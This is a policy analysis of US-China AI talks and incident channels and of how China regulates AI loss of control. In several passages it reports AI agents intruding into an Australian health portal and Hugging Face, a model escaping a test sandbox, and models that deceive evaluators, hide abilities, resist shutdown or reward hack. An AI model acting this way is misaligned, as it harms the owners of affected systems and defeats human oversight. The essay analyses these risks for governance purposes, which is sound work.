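The Chinese government cannot switch off an AI model running on computers in another country without help from foreign governments, above all the United States, where most frontier developers outside China are based. The two countries held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met near San Francisco and agreed to hold them.

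### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States sent a large delegation to the talks in Geneva and had high hopes for them. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to American export controls.

Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, offers two explanations. Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap when Americans propose limits on any capability. They were also less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match people at every intellectual task, so loss of control seemed abstract to them and not very relevant to how AI was spreading in China. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China is so uninterested. He says Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that China is not behind by choice.

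This account comes mostly from the American side. CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) reports only that the delegations discussed AI's technological risks and global governance. The idea of runaway AI was familiar in Beijing. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, in which governments warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and TC260 published its scenario of AI competing with humanity four months after the Geneva talks. The foreign ministry officials who led China's delegation may not have known this work well. More probably, they saw little reason to discuss limits on AI with a government that was restricting China's supply of chips.

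China and the United States reached one understanding in 2024, when Xi and Biden met in Lima that November and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In CCTV's Chinese wording, they also agreed to develop military uses of AI prudently and responsibly. A nuclear force could comply and still use AI to detect incoming missiles or rank targets, as long as a person decided whether to fire. The Los Angeles Times therefore goes further than the text when it describes the understanding as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The leaders set up no way to check compliance.

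Sullivan called the understanding "a breaking of the seal". He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but found little interest.

### The agreement of September 2026

Interest returned in the spring of 2026 because of Mythos, one of the two American models that Chen Yixin later named as a danger. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions, before Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, about an emergency channel. Both governments worried mainly about what a person could do with such a powerful hacking tool, whereas in Geneva the Americans had wanted to discuss AI that nobody controls.

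Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold new talks. Former American officials argued that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say little.

Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the first round shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. China's commerce ministry said the round was part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

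This setting has advantages because He and Bessent already know each other and have the authority to make deals. But a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the work on AI incidents, and Chinese negotiators can now raise export controls in the same talks. The arrangement also puts an economic team in charge of AI incidents, though the CAC and its emergency centre have more expertise in them.

After the visit, the White House announced the results in a fact sheet, and China announced them through Xinhua, its state news agency. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American text, and *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese version in English.

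| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI-related incidents |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and on 29 September he ordered the American government to use it. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the term, but it does not appear in Xinhua's announcement. In safety research, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people in nearly every field, so readers who take the American name in that sense could think the channel is for a future danger. The American and Chinese announcements otherwise match closely, so both governments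 are evidently describing the same channel and the same present-day systems.

Neither text mentions loss of control. China's account of the leaders' talks comes closer to doing so. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse and abuse, and that he repeated his line about human control.

It is unclear when the channel began operating. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, said in a CCTV programme in early October that he understood it was already running. But in November Bessent said the two governments were still setting it up, so Rudd was probably too optimistic.

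### The November round and the Shenzhen summit

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit, Bessent set out what he expected from the next round. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the two countries to share testing methods and set up a direct way to alert each other. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) adds that the methods were for testing advanced models before release, and that he also wanted the two countries to compare ways of keeping human judgment "firmly in command".

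A commentary by the state media outlet China Economic Net proposes a similar but broader agenda for the dialogue. It would cover limits on how people use AI, the controllability of systems, malicious use and the handling of sudden dangers. The commentary also proposes joint work on public-interest research and global rules, and complains about technology and trade barriers. Pre-release testing could fit both agendas, and would be a particularly useful topic for China because its compulsory chatbot tests mainly concern content.

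United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported on 21 November that China and the United States had confirmed 27 November for the next round of their AI dialogue, after several discussions about the agenda and participants. It is unconfirmed whether they met that day or what, if anything, they agreed.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. United Daily News, citing Xinhua, reports that Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent AI security risks and always keep AI under human control. They also agreed on an action plan for US-China relations as a whole.

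Trump's remarks on AI regulation are hard to reconcile. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI regulation for safety and would work together on reasonable rules, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. He told NBC that they agreed guardrails were good, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, HuffPost Greece reports from Reuters. Yet in Shenzhen he had warned that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. He may have meant that he accepts some national rules but rejects global ones, which would leave few rules for the two countries to write together.

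On 20 November, Bessent made the most specific claim about the Shenzhen talks. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese accounts give Xi's general position on human control but don't mention weapons. Both governments put the Lima understanding in writing, so it is a firmer commitment, though a narrower one.

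Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. He first spoke of human involvement in "any" military decision that AI makes, then only of "major" operations. The first would cover shooting down a drone, but the second probably wouldn't. And a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on AI recommendations. He says the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its enemies, which would increase that pressure.

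A recent American case shows both the value and the limits of human checks. According to CCTV, CNN reported in September that an American military intelligence system had mistaken a merchant ship's cargo for nuclear material. The navy was preparing to board the ship when an officer examined the intelligence report more closely and found that an analyst had written it with a chatbot's help. The officer prevented the boarding, but several other people had already accepted the mistake.

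### What an incident channel needs

Journalists and officials have compared the planned channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That line, an encrypted telegraph link opened in August 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, connected two governments that each commanded their own missiles. In an AI incident, by contrast, the best-informed people would probably work for a private company, and both governments might know nothing until the company reported it.

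Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country first needs a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents. China's existing reporting duty falls mainly on the owner of the damaged network, so if AI agents from a Chinese laboratory got into an American hospital's network, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) might have no report to pass on.

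A legal duty would not help until the company noticed the problem. According to CCTV, OpenAI discovered its agent's June intrusion into the Australian health portal only during a review in August. Better monitoring inside the company could have saved months, while a direct line between governments could have saved at most the few weeks OpenAI then took to tell Australia.

The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that they have not specified the incidents or what they would tell each other. The Americans had proposed a system for incidents that threaten national security, a phrase each government could interpret as it liked. Triolo suggests that one reportable incident could be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in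 either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Triolo's threshold is much lower than Chan's. An intrusion like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's but probably not Chan's. An escape like Kimi K3's, in which the model reportedly left a test sandbox without breaking into anyone else's system, would meet neither. A low threshold would give earlier warning but might produce so many notices that officials stopped reading them. A high threshold might delay the first notice until after the hospital had closed its emergency department.

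The channel also needs people who understand the messages. Someone at the hospital would want to know whether the agents were still running, which network addresses they were using and how to block them. A vice-premier's office could not answer those questions. Triolo thinks dedicated technical staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. In China, CNCERT would be a natural choice. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

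Protecting secrets may be the hardest problem, because a more useful warning would also reveal more. Suppose an American company's AI agents got into a Chinese power company through a previously unknown software flaw. A full warning would describe the flaw, and Chinese intelligence could use it against every American company with the same software until somebody fixed it. A Chinese developer would have the same worry about warning the United States. The two governments could agree to immediately share network addresses and instructions for blocking an attack, but to share details of the flaw only after a fix was available. Triolo thinks a channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

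The recipient might not believe even a prompt and detailed warning. Sisson distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government would have good reason to warn of an accident but would be unlikely to announce its own attack. It could also attack on purpose and then claim that an agent had escaped. The MSS, which has told the public to expect hostile states, would suspect this. Evidence that the victim can check would make the claim of an accident more credible. For example, the developer might say that it would stop its agents at noon, and the intrusion might then end at noon. This would still not prove that the escape was unintended.

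None of this requires much trust between the two countries. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be content at first for them to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do within its own system.

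### Response levels instead of red lines

Liu Chong of CICIR, a Beijing think tank with close ties to the Ministry of State Security, proposes response levels that change with the risk, rather than fixed red lines. This could help with the problem of thresholds.

A red line forbids something outright. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Such a rule is easy to state, but governments may argue for weeks over whether a system has crossed it, as the dispute about Kimi K3's test suggests. It also does not cover what they should do when a system is getting close.

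With graded levels, governments could act on incomplete evidence. If the incident channel used them, an unexplained sandbox escape might lead only to an exchange between technical staff, while an agent spreading through foreign networks would justify a call between ministers and a joint effort to shut it down.

The weakness of graded risk levels is that someone has to set them, and a government that wanted to protect a national champion could always find reasons to call the risk low. Crossing a published red line would at least be embarrassing. Graded levels therefore suit ambiguous incidents better than irreversible decisions. Whether a machine may launch nuclear weapons calls for a red line, and China has already accepted something close to one.

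### China's reply to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed support.

Chinese state media answered within two days. Channel NewsAsia reports that the Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global governance. China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared it to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

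On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The same day, TC260 released Framework 3.0, which also warns about loss of control. The next day, Guo called for prompt safeguards against AI getting out of control. According to PTI, he was responding to questions about the warnings from the American industry, and said no country or company could find a solution on its own.

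Guo's two statements can be reconciled. The Chinese government acknowledges in its own documents that AI might escape human control, but it objects to American companies deciding how the world should respond, and to the idea that fear of AI should limit China's development.

There is a good case for Chinese suspicion of calls to slow AI development. The companies making them are ahead, and a general slowdown would tend to keep them ahead. Chinese companies would be holding back voluntarily while American export controls restricted them further. They would also have no assurance that the United States would slow down too, because Trump immediately rejected the idea and declared, "Whoever wins AI, wins!"

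Later events strengthened that case. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Four days later Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department had helped write the new rule, so the American official who leads the AI dialogue also helps to run the restrictions that China most resents. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

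But the leading companies would lose the most by slowing down. If American companies paused for six months and Chinese companies carried on, much of the lead that AISI measured on cyber tasks could disappear. A plan to preserve dominance would therefore need China to slow down too, or export controls strict enough to stop it from catching up.

The companies' motives also don't affect whether the danger is real. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, whatever Altman hoped to gain by talking about it, and TC260 cites the same kind of behaviour. If developers cannot yet prevent such behaviour, building more capable agents quickly is risky in either country. The Global Times came close to conceding this when it argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". Its argument supports including China in an agreement, but it gives no reason not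 to slow down.

An agreement depends largely on whether any terms would be fair to both sides. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask for relief from export controls in return for slowing AI development. An American negotiator could answer that a country would need advanced chips to break the agreement. Both would also want proof that the other had slowed down, which is hard to get because companies train models in private.

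Beijing does not seem to have proposed its own terms for a delay, though the chatbot delays of 2023 suggest that it will accept one when it sets the conditions.

### The United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China wants the United Nations to have the main role in governing AI. On 28 September a foreign journalist asked Guo whether the new channel with Washington meant that China was changing its position, since the channel seemed closer to the limited arrangement that the United States prefers. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, Guo said that China had always supported the UN as the main channel and was also willing to talk to the United States. He did not say whether a bilateral arrangement could serve as a framework for the world.

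The UN appeals to China partly because developing countries are a majority there, and many of them share its interest in cheap technology and its dislike of export controls. China can also present itself as a supporter of global rules without having to accept strict ones soon, because nearly 200 governments rarely agree on anything demanding. A cynic would say that China favors the UN only for this reason. But if a model copied itself to servers in a third country, an agreement between the United States and China would not be enough, and the UN is one of the few places where that country would have a seat.

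China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. China has promoted it mainly as a way to share the benefits of AI with poorer countries and coordinate rules. The organization could eventually help those countries monitor the Chinese open-weight models that many of them use, which would be a real contribution to keeping AI under human control. But it has no evident power to inspect a developer or order a shutdown.

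The United States opposes governance of this kind. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the bilateral dialogue in September but said that it must not "drift toward global governance", and the administration has asked the G20 group of large economies to leave AI alone. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit, which the United States is hosting in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

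## Whether the measures amount to real preparation

Talks with other governments can spread only the safeguards that somebody already has at home. To say that China is seriously preparing for loss of control is to make four claims at once:

1. Chinese officials mean AI that people cannot direct or stop, and not only AI in the wrong hands.
2. The country's decision-makers share this worry. It does not belong only to the experts who draft documents or the diplomats who quote them.
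3. Officials turn their guidance into duties that companies must obey.
4. Those duties apply to the developers of the strongest models before they put a model to use.

All four have to be true. Leaders could be sincerely worried and still have no rules, or have strict rules that apply only once a dangerous model is running.

### What officials mean by losing control

TC260 describes hostile people and disobedient models in separate clauses of Framework 3.0. A drafter concerned only with misuse would have had little reason to write about models that hide their abilities from evaluators, because that can happen without any criminal involvement. Wang Lihong's September warning about models that bypass sandboxes and attack live systems is just as hard to explain as a worry about criminals.

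Other parts of the government still write mostly about misuse. Chen Yixin did not include loss of control among his six risks. AI Safety in China reports that the government flagged the combination of AI with dual-use chemicals in its November 2025 arms control white paper, which is a concern about what people might make.

Sheehan and Singer raise a subtler doubt when they describe the fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". Perhaps officials care mainly about the party's control. For a runaway agent this makes little difference. A model that doesn't follow its operator's instructions won't follow the regulator's either, so even an official who cares only about the party has reason to want a working off switch. The two kinds of control differ only in a case like a model that answers every political question as the censors wish but tampers with its shutdown script.

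When officials at the CAC and TC260 use the phrase "loss of control", they therefore mean AI escaping human control at least sometimes, while the state security minister mostly does not. The draft of the mandatory agent standard will be a good check on this conclusion. If its tests cover only harmful output and leaked data, the clauses on deception and refused shutdown will look like they were copied from foreign research and never meant to be used.

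### What the leadership believes

Sheehan and Singer conclude that the 2025 edition of the framework was written mainly for a domestic audience, which makes it better evidence of what officials in Beijing think than a framework written for foreigners would be. They cite its launch at a domestic event and the programme of Chinese standards that the first edition had already led to. They also note that a week later China took something quite different to the United Nations, an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative" that encourages other countries to spread AI through their economies. If Beijing had wanted to impress foreigners with its fear of runaway AI, the United Nations would have been the place to express it.

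Thorbecke takes the opposite view of Framework 3.0 and thinks its English version is clearly aimed at Western readers. But the earlier editions had English versions too, and the file for the third gives the complete Chinese text first, followed by the English. The release date doesn't suggest that the framework was aimed at Washington either, since TC260 always publishes it in September.

Even a text for domestic use may not reflect what Xi or the Politburo believes. Many of the framework's drafters come from universities and institutes, and Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that much of China's lively academic debate on AI governance seemed to have little influence on policy. The evidence of the top leaders' views consists mainly of Xi's speech in July, his remarks to Trump and the mention of AI safety in the national emergency plan. The plan is probably the best evidence of the three, because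 it was not written for a foreign audience.

China's leaders may believe in the risk and still give it low priority. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025, before the Mythos announcement and the Hugging Face intrusion, that China "weighs development opportunities more heavily than risk in both rhetoric and practice". They added that the framework's technical detail might be a sign that Beijing was starting to give real weight to what had been mostly symbolic talk about safety. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation with Sheehan from May 2026, portrays a leadership that pays more attention to AI safety than before but has not made up its mind. The order of priorities had not changed by September, when TC260 published its warning about self-accelerating AI in a document that calls innovation the first priority.

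This fits Brian Tse's view, quoted in The Standard, that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in framing and priority. Tse knows both groups well, though his organisation promotes cooperation between them and so has some interest in finding agreement. The difference in framing may not matter much, since an official who calls AI "governable" could write the same rule as one who calls it a threat to humanity. The difference in priority matters more, because an official who expects AI to escape in twenty years will spend this year's budget on something else. The state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority did so because it considered the risk far off.

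Some Chinese executives think their models are still too weak to pose this danger. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. Thorbecke quotes him suggesting that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", although he acknowledged a need for balance. Engineers can hardly study a fault that their models don't yet have, but speeding up is bad advice because the first serious case might come from the model that developers had hurried to build.

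Chinese developers also have reason to think that some of these faults have already appeared. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and his co-authors warn in a recent paper that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". Thorbecke adds that China has nearly 1,000 large language models and that its companies are investing heavily in agents, so opportunities for misbehaviour are growing quickly even if no Chinese model leads the world.

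China's leaders probably believe that AI could escape human control, but see this as one risk among many and no reason to slow down for now. If the party held back a leading Chinese model because its developer could not control it, that would suggest a much stronger belief than any speech could. If Xi's line about human control disappeared from domestic documents after the talks with Washington failed, that would suggest the line had served a diplomatic purpose.

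### From guidance to duty

Sheehan and Singer give the labelling of AI-generated content as their example of guidance that became binding. TC260 issued voluntary advice on such labels in August 2023. Since 1 September 2025, a CAC rule and a mandatory national standard have required online services in China to put visible labels on AI-generated material that could mislead people and to record its origin in the file's metadata. The change from advice to requirement took about two years, which is fast compared with most countries.

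This example makes the system look slightly better than it is. Chinese companies had been legally required to label synthetic media since January 2023, under the rules on "deep synthesis", so the later standard mostly specified how to do it. No comparable rule yet requires developers to be able to stop their models. Labels are also easy to check. An inspector can see whether a picture has one, but finding out whether a model would resist shutdown may take weeks.

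No provision aimed specifically at loss of control seems to have become binding in the same way by late 2026. The ethics review measures of March 2026 come closest, but they mostly leave the review to the company's own committee. The agent standard is still in preparation.

The agent standard may lose requirements before it is final, as China's rules on AI companions did. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final companion rules, in force since July 2026, ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors and strengthen child protection in other ways. But officials removed requirements that companies would have found difficult to implement at scale. Companies also help draft TC260's standards, and they would have a strong case for leaving out a test for deception, which would be similarly difficult to implement.

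The industry ministry's draft standards on humanoid robots would also be mandatory. According to Head Topics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*, a robot would have to identify itself as a machine, ask for consent before intimate contact and avoid encouraging emotional dependency. The draft also includes a one-click kill switch that turns off the robot's emotional modes. TC260 suggested one-click control for "extreme situations" in 2025, and it now appears in a draft mandatory standard, but for a quite different problem.

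Beijing can impose a duty on AI companies within a day when it considers the matter urgent, so a lack of legal means does not explain the slow progress on loss of control. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to China's catalogue of export controls. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. The ministry invited comments for a month but ordered exporters to register at once, before the catalogue had changed. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions. Registration applies when a company sells or licenses the technology abroad, or when a foreign owner takes control of it. It does not regulate how a model behaves.

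Officials have responded quickly to AI agents, but so far only with voluntary guidance. When the agent OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, CNCERT warned about it, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". CNCERT then wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers, and TC260 drafted a practice guide on installing, configuring, using and removing such agents. This was a sensible response to a new product, but the danger that the newsletter AI Safety in China highlights from the ministry's manual is the spread of misinformation.

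### What regulators enforce

The CAC's largest AI enforcement campaign has concerned content and consumer abuse. It began in April 2025, and in June the regulator reported that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed about 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content and punished some 3,700 accounts. The targets included apps that undress people in photographs, face-swapping without consent, unregistered services and missing labels. There seems to be no public case of a Chinese regulator penalising a developer because its model exceeded its permissions or deceived a tester.

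Companies tend to prepare for the checks they expect. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, people in the Chinese industry were still focused on American chip restrictions, model filing, content compliance, rules for humanlike chatbots and copyright in training data. Many Chinese experts also felt that their country already had a fairly comprehensive system of AI governance, and asked why the United States, which lacks a basic federal framework, should lead the conversation on safety. The question is fair, but extensive rules on matters such as chatbot filing could make officials feel better prepared for a loss of control than they are.

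New official tests have similar priorities. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, the journalist Richard Chen (2026) describes a state-led benchmark, begun in July, that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (a model's confident false statements). These are worth measuring, but they have little to do with whether a model accepts an order to stop.

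A defender of the Chinese approach could answer that regulators cannot punish behaviour that no rule defines, so the lack of cases is not separate evidence of indifference. The content system also lets officials register services, test them and keep them off the market, which many governments cannot do. Adding tests of a model's behaviour to that system would be much easier than building a new system from nothing, an argument Sheehan has made about cyberattacks. This is a good reason to think China could prepare quickly, though it has not yet done so.

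Two events would change the conclusion about binding duties: a final agent standard with a pass-or-fail test of whether an operator can stop an uncooperative agent, and a penalty for a company that fails the test. One such penalty would probably get more attention from Chinese developers than a fourth framework.

### Commitments and tests at Chinese developers

China's binding rules mostly apply once a company offers a service to the public, so what happens before then depends largely on developers' choices. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies including Zhipu (Z.ai) promised to publish a framework defining which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled these commitments, though compliance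 was patchy in other countries too.

Seventeen Chinese companies endorsed the domestic commitments of December 2024, according to AI Safety in China. DeepSeek was missing from the second round in July 2025, AI Frontiers notes, which weakened a pledge meant to cover the leading developers. The research institute CAICT also runs safety assessments, but a company that expects a bad result can stay away, since CAICT invites companies to register for them, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

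The most serious Chinese work on loss of control has come from outside the leading companies. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. A model below the framework's "yellow line" can go into ordinary use with continued monitoring. If a model crosses that line, developers should strengthen safeguards and restrict who may use it. If it crosses the higher "red line", they should suspend its development or deployment.

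The laboratory then tested recent models in seven areas, including self-replication, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research. No model crossed a red line. Most stayed in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow line. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out that most also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

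These results are more than a year old, which is a long time for AI models, and laboratory tests are only a substitute for observing an agent in use. Still, unlike TC260's risk grades, the scheme assesses models by their abilities and specifies what should happen when one passes a threshold, even if it has no customers. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not required to use the scheme, but the laboratory's director chairs a working group on AI safety standards, so parts of it may be included in rules that they have to follow.

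Concordia AI also compares models from different companies on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The first edition, in late 2025, assessed about 50 models from 15 Chinese, American and European developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. For each area, Concordia combines the results of tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards into a risk index, which is highest for highly capable models with weak safeguards.

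In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* published the results for early 2026 under a headline saying that safeguards against misuse had improved while loss-of-control safety stagnated. In August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The August figures are harder to interpret because Concordia had launched a new version of the platform three weeks earlier, and a change in the tests can move an index even when the models stay the same. The May contrast between misuse and loss of control is more informative. Customers, journalists and regulators everywhere complain when a model helps a criminal, but hardly anyone outside a company can see whether its models have become easier to control.

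### How outsiders grade Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies, three of them Chinese. Seven reviewers examined evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged their marks on a scale from 0 to 4.3. One reviewer was Zeng Yi, the Renmin University professor who wants neutral bodies to monitor AI companies. The table gives the results for the Chinese companies and three American ones.

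| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control, its internal monitoring and its support for safety research, so it is the column most relevant to loss of control. No company scored well in it. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause. The lowest overall score, 0.33, went to the French company Mistral, so weak safety practice is not limited to Chinese companies.

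The grades partly measure how much companies disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that reviewers relied largely on published policies, research and disclosures, plus a survey that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would get a poor grade. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI. The index does not cover Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 came out after the cutoff for evidence.

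Low marks for disclosure still matter for control, because other companies and regulators cannot check a safeguard that nobody has described. None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework. The reviewers thought the companies' ratings largely reflected the Chinese regulatory environment rather than the companies' own initiative, and called complete deference to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. In other words, Chinese rules do improve the behaviour of Chinese companies, but where those rules do not cover loss of control, a company that does only what the government requires will do nothing about it.

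The index did credit Z.ai with some ability to respond to incidents and to reduce threats from models it uses internally. In August 2026, Z.ai also delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. It reserved the model's most sensitive hacking functions for vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

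The delay matters as a precedent because a Chinese company decided on its own that a finished model was not ready for general release. However, the delay addressed misuse rather than loss of control, and the restriction will last only as long as the weights stay private. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would not be able to control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

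Other companies made changes in the autumn. Concordia's October newsletters mention a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on using Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks, and work at DeepSeek on reducing reward hacking by agents. DeepSeek's work is the most relevant to loss of control, because it concerns how a model behaves when its user hasn't asked for anything harmful. These steps came after the index closed, so Chinese companies may score higher in the next edition.

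### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept them. China has made no such proposal. According to Channel NewsAsia, China relies on obligations on developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

The two approaches differ most in timing. A Chinese regulator usually first tests a model when a company files it for public use, and does so by asking it questions. An evaluator working inside the company could follow the model during training, read the logs of agents at work and promptly ask engineers about strange results. During the exercise that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, that evaluator might have noticed that agents in supposedly separate environments were exchanging messages. A filing test could not have caught this because the model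 was not yet a product.

But Anthropic's evaluators would be there at the company's invitation. Unless somebody gives them the power to stop a training run, they can only report what they see, and the companies' record on pause commitments is a reason to doubt that a voluntary promise will hold when a competitor is close. The CAC doesn't need a company's invitation, and it can refuse to register a chatbot. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries the people who know most about testing models often lack authority, while the officials with authority lack the skill to evaluate frontier models. In June 2026, the American government began to build a classified process for evaluating cyber capabilities, but taking part is voluntary.

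China could put people inside companies without much political difficulty. In 2015 the Ministry of Public Security announced that it would open police offices at major internet companies to deal with fraud and the spread of rumours. But police officers would make poor evaluators. They lack the training, they are not independent of the state, and engineers may be less frank about a near miss with someone who can arrest them. A better Chinese version might use staff from Shanghai AI Laboratory or a similar institute, who would have a legal right to see the logs and would report directly to the CAC. However, the laboratory builds its own models, so developers might suspect its staff of passing secrets to a rival.

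More testers would help under either system. Wang Zhiwei's call for regular tests of guardrails suggests that staff at the Cyberspace Administration of China are aware of this.

For now, Chinese duties on loss of control barely apply to the strongest models before deployment. This assessment would change if a rule required developers to notify a regulator when a model in training exceeded a set level of ability, and to let qualified outsiders test it before employees used it widely. It could also change if DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot voluntarily published tests of whether a new model accepts correction and shutdown, then delayed the model's release because it failed.
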